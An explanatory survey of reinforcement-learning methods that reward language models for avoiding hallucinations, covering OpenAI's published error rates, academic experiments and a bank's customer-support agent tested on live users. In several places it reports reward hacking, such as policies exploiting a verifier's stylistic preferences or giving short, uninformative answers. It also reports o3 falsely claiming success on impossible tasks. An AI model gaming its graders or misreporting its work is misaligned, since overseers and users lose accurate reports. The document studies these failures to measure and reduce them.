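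Results can also differ on tests of faithfulness, which measure how often models add unsupported material to a supplied text. The company Vectara ran such a test and found rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. GPT-4o's rate left little room for improvement, and the test provides almost no information about how often GPT-5 misremembers a date.

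### OpenAI's grader and its later figures

OpenAI had people independently check claims that its grader had extracted, and their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But the grader flagged at most 13% of any model's claims, so in a random sample, errors that only the grader caught could explain disagreement on at most about 13% of claims, not 25%. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged claims. If so, the 75% agreement rate doesn't show how accurate the grader is on ordinary answers.

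Later figures on the same two measures come from the system card for GPT-5.2, as reported by the news site Aigazine:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The newer figures for GPT-5 Thinking don't match the original ones. Its share of wrong claims is about a quarter of the earlier 4.5%, but its share of answers with a major error is 7.3%, up from 4.8%. OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grader, so the rates of wrong claims for o3 (12.7%) and GPT-5.2 (0.8%) should not be compared directly. Within the newer test, GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's, a drop of 0.7 points, but GPT-5.1 had done slightly worse than GPT-5.

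By July 2026 OpenAI was using a different test, described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), based on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. These conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates don't represent normal use. The test may also favor newer models, since it includes only conversations in which an older model made an error.

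Press accounts of GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026, report a much larger improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the model as "a significant step up on factuality and coding". Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) cites company figures showing that the error rate on an internal benchmark, with low reasoning effort, fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for the new model, a drop of 37 points, or 69%.

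The newspaper doesn't say whether these are shares of claims or of answers. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, takes the second figure to mean that the model fails in roughly one response in six, but it could instead be a share of claims. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, again evaluates hallucinations on cases flagged by users. If the 16.7% comes from a similar set, Terra's error rate in everyday use should be much lower.

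### Reinforcement learning without a hallucination reward

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a detector reward, because successive models differ in many ways. Controlled experiments can isolate a reward's effect better, including when the reward ignores hallucination. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They then asked the models questions that have no answer and counted how often their responses acknowledged this.

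To make unanswerable questions, the researchers had o3-mini edit solvable problems, for example by deleting a necessary number or making a condition ambiguous. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edited problems by hand and judged about 87% to be unanswerable. Every prompt included an instruction for the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

Ordinary training made all four models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the trained models declined fewer than 10% of the questions on each of the three tests. Song and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax. One would expect it when "I don't know" is rewarded no more than a wrong guess.

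Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and reward the model for declining those. This requires no hallucination detector, because the trainer already knows which problems have no answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
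| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) correct | 57% | 50% |

Results were similar for the other 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but the smallest model learned to decline reliably only when at least 30% of its problems were unanswerable. Song and colleagues tested accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics, and a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The 99% could therefore reflect either good judgment that transferred from mathematics to general facts or excessive caution.

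Many studies of detector rewards start from reasoning models already trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, so part of the reduction in hallucination they report may only undo the hallucination tax from that earlier training. The tax might also help explain why o3 did so much worse than GPT-4o on biographies, though OpenAI's figures can't establish the cause.

### A binary reward for whole answers

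In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) added a detector to this kind of training and tested a wide range of other abilities. They trained two finished reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward they call binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR).

The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google with the recorded answer and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages most relevant to the policy's answer, and Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

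This standard is more lenient than VeriScore's because it accepts claims that the passages never mention. It therefore avoids flagging true but obscure details, but it also misses made-up claims that no saved page addresses. Checking the whole answer in one pass was two to four times as fast as extracting and checking claims with VeriScore.

The researchers compared binary RAR with four other ways of training on the same kind of data. Two were offline: fine-tuning on the most factual of eight answers, and direct preference optimization on pairs of answers. The other two used GRPO, with either a general quality rating from a language model or VeriScore's share of supported claims as the reward. In the results for Qwen3-8B, the first column averages the share of wrong claims on two sets of long answers, and the second averages the share of wrong answers on two sets of short questions. AlpacaEval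 measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length:

| Training | Wrong claims, long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
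| GRPO, binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut the share of wrong claims by 24.4 percentage points, a relative reduction of 39%. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. Rewarding general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

On long answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, binary RAR beat the VeriScore reward by only three points. They differed more clearly in answer quality, as the VeriScore policy lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval. It had learned to make vague, safe statements and to add true but irrelevant facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found the same problem with a precision reward and added a relevance term to counter it. Chen and colleagues' VeriScore baseline apparently had no such term, so the comparison doesn't show that binary RAR would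 beat that paper's full method.

A better test of strictness used the same verifier but asked it to rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The policy learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain writing styles, which suggests that the binary verdict itself helps. When the reward was the share of claims that weren't contradicted, the policy again drifted toward less relevant facts. These results favor all-or-nothing scoring, whereas BALTO's comparison mostly favored rewarding the share of supported claims. The lenient standard may explain the difference, because more answers should pass and there should be fewer groups in which every answer scores zero.

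### Fewer claims, more abstentions

Binary RAR made answers much shorter. The average Qwen3-8B biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims therefore fell 76%, from 21.2 per biography to 5.0. The published hallucination rate for biographies fell only 40%, from 76.2% to 45.8%, because the total number of claims shrank too.

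Dividing wrong claims by all claims in these counts also gives lower rates than the published ones, 71% before training and 37% after. The published rates are probably averages over answers, so a short biography of an obscure person counts as much as a long one of a celebrity.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. The figures here are percentages of all questions, with the correct answers calculated from the published rates. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions:

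| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA, after | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA, before | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA, after | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Training reduced the model's incorrect answers by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA, which are relative reductions of 62% and 43%. The paper's abstract mislabels the percentage-point figures as percentages. On PopQA, the model lost about one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA, it avoided fewer than five wrong answers for each correct one it lost. When told to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training on both tests, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

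Surprisingly, the model didn't abstain on everything. Binary RAR gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer, so a guess never earns more on average than abstaining. The KL penalty is the main reason the model still gives correct answers. Chen and colleagues found that with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model could exploit the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and that tripling the coefficient prevented this. A developer who copies the reward without tuning the penalty could get a much less useful model.

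### Effects on mathematics, coding and instructions

Other skills changed little under binary RAR:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 83.5 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| MBPP (coding) | 67.4 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 62.4 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 58.5 |
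| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult prompts) | 18.7 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 12.5 |

Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by one or two points in both models. The test has about 500 prompts, so a change of that size could be due to chance. Mathematics and coding scores barely changed under any of the methods, probably because the training prompts had little to do with either.

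The researchers also set a rule to stop training if any of these skill scores dropped by more than 10%. That is sensible, but it means they used the same tests to decide when to stop and to judge the result. Different skill tests would give stronger evidence that training did not reduce these skills.

### KnowRL: checking the reasoning

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies a detector to the reasoning that comes before the answer, whereas binary RAR judges the answer itself. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into single facts and checks each one against passages from Wikipedia. The reward has three parts: the share of facts that are supported, the answer score described earlier, which gives partial credit for refusing, and a format score of 1 if the format is right or −1 if it is wrong.

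With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. The researchers also trained the model with parts of the reward removed. All figures are percentages of 300 questions, and the correct answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns:

| Reward | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| Format only | 74.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
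| Format and facts | 80.7 | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| Format and answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 2.0 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7 | 40.7 | 1.7 |
| All three, with −1 for refusing | 78.7 | 20.3 | 1.0 |

The model answered only about five of the 300 questions correctly, both before and after training. The whole improvement came from refusing more often, and most of it came from the reward for refusing rather than from the detector. Adding the detector to the other two parts of the reward prevented nine more wrong answers. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the detector raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. When only facts and format were rewarded, the model was wrong more often on SimpleQA than before training, perhaps because accurate statements in the reasoning don't stop it from guessing at the end.

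The detector may have helped with reasoning. The version trained on facts and format did best on GPQA, answering 47.5% correctly, up from 40.9% before training. The complete reward lowered the model's GPQA score to 36.9%, but raised that of a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B, from 37.4% to 42.4%.

Ren and colleagues repeated the main test but sampled answers more randomly and averaged over five answers per question. The untrained DeepSeek model was wrong 62.5% of the time, down from 78.0% in the main test, and the trained one was wrong 48.3% of the time. The change in sampling lowered the untrained model's rate by about 15 points, roughly as much as training did in the repeated test. Hallucination rates from papers that use different sampling settings are therefore not directly comparable.

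### What companies disclose about training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* described using detected hallucinations in training data for a reward model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described a more direct method in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. It trained a judge to find sentences with factual claims that the context does not support, and used that judge as a reward model.

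In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI lists reducing factual hallucinations as a focus of training, both when the model browses and when it relies on its own knowledge, but describes the factuality grader only as an evaluation tool. To reduce sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, OpenAI scored the model's responses and used the score as a reward signal. The factuality grader could have been used as a reward in the same way, but nothing in the card shows that it was.

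According to the card, OpenAI also gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were impossible because of disabled browsing tools, missing images or other obstacles, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. As with Song and colleagues' unanswerable problems, the trainer doesn't have to detect each false statement, because any claim of success is false.

The improvements were large on tests that resembled the training tasks. With broken browsing tools, 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. With missing images, the figures were 9% and 87%. On AbstentionBench, an outside collection of unanswerable and poorly specified questions, gpt-5-thinking recognized 53% of the cases where it should abstain, up from 44% for o3. This smaller improvement suggests that what the model learned transferred only partly to other kinds of questions, although the two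 models also differ in other ways.

OpenAI's 2026 publications add little about factuality rewards. The hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 card covers only evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but does not specify what the graders check. The falls in OpenAI's published error rates are therefore not evidence about how well detector rewards work.

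### When the training grader also scores the result

When developers measure hallucinations with the same grader they used in training, the improvement usually looks larger than it is. This can happen even if the model doesn't exploit the grader, because training reduces the errors the grader can detect but not the others, and the final score counts mostly detectable errors.

Suppose that a model makes 20 errors per 100 claims, ten of them wrong dates and ten wrong explanations. The grader catches 80% of the wrong dates but only 20% of the wrong explanations, and raises no false alarms. Training then cuts the wrong dates to two and leaves the explanations unchanged:

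| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True errors | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| Errors that the training grader flags | 10 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Errors that a grader catching half of each kind flags | 10 | 6 | 40% |

Both graders flag ten errors before training, so the second is no better overall. It gives the right answer because the errors it misses are unrelated to what the training changed.

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by using Qwen3-32B during training and two versions of GPT-4.1 for the final scores on long answers. Their evaluation criterion also differs from the training reward, because it counts a claim as correct only if the evidence supports it, while the reward penalizes only contradictions. Both procedures still depend on retrieved text, so neither can detect an error that the text repeats. SimpleQA, which Ren and colleagues used, is less vulnerable to this because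 it gives the judge a correct answer to compare with each reply.

For released models, readers often can't tell how independent of training the evaluation grader was. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 card that reinforcement learning can teach models to "'trick' fallible graders". Developers could address this by stating whether they used the evaluation grader, or a closely related one, in training, and by scoring the same answers with other graders.

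## A customer-support agent trained this way and tested on live traffic

Companies rarely say whether they train a product against a hallucination detector. T-Tech's November 2026 paper, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describes an agent trained this way, from its training data to its test on live customers. The agent answers questions about a bank's referral program, in which customers can earn bonuses for inviting friends. T-Tech built it on the language model Qwen3.6-27B.

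The agent has seven read-only tools for looking up the customer's applications and offers and searching a knowledge base of 12 files. After each message, it can answer, ask a question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or return the customer to the general support system if the topic has changed. Before answering, it drafts a reply and checks it against the evidence and the service rules.

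### Checking what operators had told customers

Human operators can see records that the support agent can't, so a model trained to imitate their past replies may learn to state things it can't know. T-Tech therefore had a GPT-5.2 agent called Walker split 2,760 operator replies into claims and check each claim against the knowledge base and the recorded tool results.

Walker verified 74.8% of the 8,680 claims, but only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims. About half of the unverified claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. The rest concerned product rules or service procedures that nobody had written down. For example, one operator had mentioned a 96-hour wait for a status update. Walker found no such rule, and an editor added it to the knowledge base.

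Walker is designed to over-flag. In a check on 100 examples, 66% of its flags were correct, and it caught 90% of the unsupported claims. If those rates hold throughout, about 18% of the operators' claims lacked support, rather than the 25% that Walker flagged.

T-Tech first tried having a model rewrite each reply without its unsupported claims, then fine-tuning Qwen on the results. The resulting agent addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test conversations, compared with 80.4% for an agent fine-tuned on conversations that GPT-5.5 had handled. Deleting a claim may leave a reply that is accurate but no longer solves the customer's problem. T-Tech therefore used the operators' verified claims only as a checklist within the reward.

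### One answer through the reward formula

The final reward combines a sum with multiplied penalties:

R = min(1, p · (0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2 · p · q) · w_rule · w_traj

Here, precision (p) is measured against the evidence the agent retrieved in that conversation. Coverage (c) is the share of the operator's verified claims that the answer conveys, and the trainer normally lowers it if the answer misses the customer's need. Finally, q is the share of the required knowledge-base sections the agent looked up.

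The rule factor is w_rule = 1 − 0.6v, where v measures the severity of rule violations from 0 to 1. The last factor, w_traj, reduces the reward when the output is malformed or the model generates more than 5,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 rates the eight answers in each group side by side, so p and c are ratings rather than exact counts, but treating them as shares makes an example easier to follow.

Suppose a customer asks why a bonus hasn't arrived, and the operator's old reply contained four verified claims. The agent's evidence supports four of the five claims it makes, so p is 0.8. It conveys three of the operator's four claims, so c is 0.75. It has read one of the two knowledge-base sections it needed, so q is 0.5. It also breaks one mandatory service rule, so v is 0.5.

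| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and coverage | 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75) | 0.66 |
| Retrieval bonus | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.66 + 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Rule factor | 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Reward | 0.74 × 0.70 | 0.52 |

Removing the unsupported claim would raise the reward to 0.65, and following the rule would raise it to 0.74. An answer that conveyed none of the operator's claims could still receive 0.3p before the bonus and penalties, so the policy gets some credit for a sound answer that differs from the operator's.

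T-Tech trained the policy for 40 steps without a KL penalty, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The training set had 4,270 past conversations, half of which required the knowledge base.

### From precision alone to the final reward

The researchers reached this formula by trying simpler ones. They tested each on 500 past conversations that the bank's old bot had passed to an operator. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged text answers that contained unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. A second GPT-5.5 judge measured intent match, the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need. The last column shows how often the agent answered in text rather than asking a question, handing over or leaving the conversation. All figures are percentages:

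| Reward | Answers flagged | Intent match | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4 | 89.4 | 81.6 |
| Harmonic mean, all claims | 39.1 | 72.6 | 81.2 |
| Harmonic mean, verified claims | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| … with retrieval bonus | 26.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| … and general rule penalty | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
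| Precision × (0.3 + 0.7 coverage), same bonus and penalty | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| … with ten specific checks instead | 8.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 |
| … and length and format penalties (final) | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

Rewarding coverage alone produced agents that usually addressed the customer's need, but the judge flagged more than three quarters of their answers, compared with 68.6% for Qwen before training. Rewarding precision alone sharply reduced the flags but also lowered intent match. Rewarding the harmonic mean of the two gave results in between. Limiting the checklist to verified claims reduced the flags under both the coverage and harmonic-mean rewards, but somewhat lowered intent match.

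Later, replacing the harmonic mean of precision and coverage with a new formula lowered the flag rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. When coverage is low, the harmonic mean gives little reward for better precision. At a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.6 to 0.9 adds only 0.03 to the harmonic mean, from 0.30 to 0.33. The same improvement adds 0.13 under the new formula, from 0.26 to 0.40.

The rule penalties account for much of the remaining improvement. The agent must not make some claims even when they are fully supported. For instance, if the customer is the invited friend, the agent may see the inviter's bonus in its records but must not disclose it. The general penalty relied on one overall rating of how well an answer followed the rules.

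To make the penalty more specific, the researchers had professional assessors comment on 674 answers, then turned recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten that the agent failed in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than operators did. The assessors complained, for example, that the agent confused the inviter with the friend, left out the payment date or ignored a customer's frustration.

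The judge also flags broken rules, so the drop from 32.5% to 8.6% overstates how much hallucination in the strict sense fell. The ten checks came with a separate penalty for missing the customer's need, so the comparison doesn't show whether the checks or the penalty raised intent match.

### Why the agent stopped looking things up

Early policies trained with the harmonic mean nearly stopped using the knowledge base and answered from memorized patterns instead. A precision score counts only retrieved evidence, so it should have discouraged this, but it was evidently too weak. GRPO also can't reinforce a search when none of the eight sampled answers includes one.

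The retrieval bonus rewards the agent for opening the relevant sections. The formula multiplies the bonus by precision, so an agent that opens the right section and then makes things up earns a smaller bonus. With the bonus weighted at 0.2, the agent retrieved more of the relevant sections and the flag rate fell from 32.5% to 26.7%. But the agent also answered fewer requests in text, and its intent match fell by eight points, so the bonus was not a clear improvement until the researchers added the rule penalties.

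Doubling the weight to 0.4 raised the flag rate to 30.7%. The researchers suspect that the cap on the reward caused the increase. If precision is 0.9 and the agent has opened every required section, an answer needs coverage of about 0.75 to earn the maximum reward of 1 at a weight of 0.2, but only 0.5 at a weight of 0.4. Improving the answer beyond that point earns nothing. This explanation is plausible, but a difference of four points on a test of this size could also be due to chance.

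When the researchers replaced the final agent's search results with exactly the right passages, its flag rate barely changed, going from 8.3% to 8.2% on 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base. Most of the remaining errors must have come from how the agent used its evidence rather than from failing to find it.

### Results on past conversations

The main comparison is with supervised fine-tuning on conversations handled by GPT-5.5, after the hallucination judge had removed those with flagged answers. All the agents used the same tools:

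| Agent | Answers flagged (%) | Intent match (%) | Text answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 86.0 | 71.7 |
| … with self-critique | 15.8 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| … with an optimized prompt | 58.6 | 84.8 | 70.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.6 | 80.4 | 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 9.4 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| GRPO, final reward | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

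The GRPO agent had the lowest flag rate and answered far more often. Per 100 conversations, it gave about 81 unflagged answers, compared with 52 for the fine-tuned agent. The two agents gave nearly the same number of flagged answers, 7.6 and 8.2 respectively. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly added sound answers where the fine-tuned agent had left the conversation or asked a question.

Intent match fell with almost every step that lowered the flag rate, and the final agent missed the customer's need in more than a quarter of conversations. Some of these misses may be false alarms, since only 65% of the intent judge's error flags on a separate set of 270 answers matched the majority view of five human annotators. But the same judge scored all the agents, so its mistakes could explain the nine-point gap only if they were unevenly distributed among the agents.

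Answers flagged for using outside knowledge fell from 6.0% with supervised fine-tuning to 0.8% with GRPO, and those flagged for rule violations fell from 12.2% to 6.3%. Answers flagged for distorting the agent's own evidence fell only from 10.2% to 8.0%. In the researchers' hypothetical examples, an agent trained with supervised fine-tuning might promise a bonus within eight days without any source, while a GRPO agent might read that the status updates within 96 hours and wrongly promise the bonus itself in that time.

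Because the researchers had used the 500 conversations repeatedly to choose between rewards, they also tested both agents on 500 new ones from two weeks later. The judge flagged 7.1% of the GRPO agent's answers and 11.2% of the fine-tuned agent's, so the improvement was not a result of choosing the reward on the first set. The GRPO agent's intent match was again lower, at 69.3% against 77.2%.

### How the judge compared with people and with other judges

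GPT-5.5 supplied scores for the training reward and also judged the results, which can make an improvement look larger than it is. The researchers tested the benchmark judge on 1,025 answers that support-quality staff had reviewed, counting an answer as wrong if at least one annotator had found an error. The judge's flags had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.74.

Together with the 291 disagreements that the researchers report, these numbers imply that annotators had faulted about 69% of the answers. A precision of 0.83 is easier to reach when errors are so common, and it could be lower for the final agent, which makes fewer errors. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.38.

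The researchers then reviewed all the disagreements. In 70 cases, annotators had marked an error because their software had garbled a currency symbol. In 40, the judge had correctly noticed that required information was missing. Another 67 involved unsupported additions that the staff considered harmless, and in 103 the judge had missed a real error. Correcting the first two groups raised kappa to 0.62. The researchers did this review themselves, but even they found that the judge had missed many errors.

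To check whether the result depended on GPT-5.5, they had three other models judge the same answers from the two agents. These are the percentages flagged:

| Judge | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2 | 1.7 | 67% |

All four judges ranked GRPO first, and the difference was statistically significant for each. The relative improvement was larger under the judges from other companies than under GPT-5.5, whereas it should have been smaller if the policy had mainly learned to score well with GPT-5.5. The absolute rates differ so much between judges, though, that "8.6% of answers flagged" means little unless the judge is named.

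### Live customers

T-Tech ran two randomized live tests. In the first, which lasted nine days and involved 19,118 customers, it compared four agents with the bank's old bot. The old bot followed a fixed tree of questions and prewritten replies. Assessors who didn't know which agent they were reviewing checked 800 conversations for each trained agent:

| Agent | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
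|---|---|---|---|
| Old bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The assessors also found claims unsupported by the agent's documents and tool results in 5.0% of the fine-tuned agent's answers and 0.6% of the final GRPO agent's. This is the study's best evidence on hallucination, because it comes from blinded human reviewers and real customers rather than from a model related to the reward. The rates are also close to the judge's offline figures for outside knowledge, 6.0% and 0.8%.

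The second test compared the final GRPO agent with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations each. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% with the old bot to 80.8% with the agent (95% confidence interval for the increase, 16.4 to 18.8 points). Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. A review of 722 of the agent's conversation segments found critical errors in 0.7%, below the 5% limit that T-Tech had set for deployment.

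A conversation may close because the customer gave up, but repeat contacts within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. Assessors found at least one error of any kind in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. Average customer satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent, at 4.38 compared with 4.45, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the rise in closed conversations probably came from changes other than the hallucination reward. The A/B test replaced the whole system at once, including the knowledge base, the tools and the model. In the first test, the fine-tuned agent was 18.9 points ahead of the old bot, and GRPO added only 2.2 more. GPT-5.5, which T-Tech had not trained, closed slightly more conversations than either version, but T-Tech wanted its own model so that it could control costs and avoid depending on an outside provider.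 Reinforcement learning contributed mainly to accuracy, but the comparison with supervised fine-tuning covers the full reward, including its coverage terms and rule checks, so it does not isolate the effect of the precision term.

After the test, T-Tech put the agent into regular service and monitored it for about five weeks. In the four full weeks, it closed between 84% and 88% of conversations on an average day. Assessors recorded an error in 12.1% of 13,615 consultations, although the mix of conversations may have differed from that in the A/B test. All of this evidence comes from one company, one language, one base model and one narrow subject. An agent that could also change accounts or make payments would have more ways to do harm, and these tests would be weak evidence of its safety.

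### Why better style did not help customers

The style variant in the first live test shows that an offline measure can be misleading. T-Tech sorted past conversations into 15 types and wrote a template for each, with the steps, level of detail and tone of a good operator reply. The variant's reward replaced coverage with a mix of style and intent scores.

In offline tests, the style variant did what the researchers had trained it to do. A judge comparing answers with the templates preferred it to the final agent in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and its average style score was higher (0.49 versus 0.39). This judge agreed reasonably well with people, with a kappa of 0.63 on 1,500 pairs of answers. But with live customers, the share of conversations the style variant closed was 5.8 points lower than the final agent's, and it saved less than half as much operator time.

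One likely reason is that the style judge had instructions to ignore whether customer-specific facts were right. An answer can follow the expected steps in the right tone and still give the wrong date. The hallucination judge flagged 23.5% of the style variant's answers offline, compared with 8.6% of the final agent's. The variant also answered in text less often (78.2% compared with 88.9%), which probably sent more customers to operators. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, and the two rewards also differed in their rule checks and in how they combined precision with the other terms.

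Intent match predicted live results no better. The fine-tuned agent scored 80.4% but closed fewer live conversations than the final agent, which scored 71.5%. The style variant scored 72.4%. Accuracy and willingness to answer predicted the live ranking of the two GRPO agents better than either measure of helpfulness.

### Other live tests

Two other companies have tested detector-based rewards with real users. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system that answers advertisers' questions, where an invented web address can cost a customer money. The team trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on a weighted sum of scores for faithfulness, style, safety and link validity. A language model judges the first three. For the fourth, a program accepts a link if it appears in the retrieved documents, or if it begins with an approved address and the page loads.

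In a two-week live test, the share of invented links fell from 0.0041% to 0.0003%. The reward may have contributed little to this drop, because Tencent had also changed the base model and the retrieval method, and a filter removes invented links before users see them. An offline comparison is more informative. With the same retrieval method, human experts found hallucinations in about 14 in 3,000 answers (0.47%) after supervised fine-tuning and about 4 (0.13%) after reinforcement learning. With Tencent's simpler retrieval method, the number of answers with hallucinations fell from about 35 to 5.

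ByteDance's customer-service model, OlaMind, has a reward closer to T-Tech's. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on human-verified labels, and it was right on 82.6% of test cases. They added its output to a GRPO reward that also covered service quality, policy compliance and business risk. In live tests against the existing model, the share of sessions that users marked as resolved rose by 28.9% in community support and 18.4% in livestream support.

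Gao and colleagues also trained a version without the hallucination reward. On a set of difficult cases, its hallucination rate was 32.7%, compared with 19.7% for the full version. The same detector supplied the reward and measured the result, so the true difference may be smaller. The base model's rate was 23.7%, and the first stage of fine-tuning, which taught it to reason and respond like an expert operator, raised this to 43.9%. Much of the hallucination reward's benefit therefore came from reversing the increase caused by earlier training. ByteDance did not test the version without this reward on live users, so the live results can't show how much the detector contributed.

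Commercial claims are even harder to interpret. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, says its Apex 2.0 model hallucinates 16.5% less than its predecessor. The company credits a stronger base model and new post-training data, and does not mention a detector-based reward.
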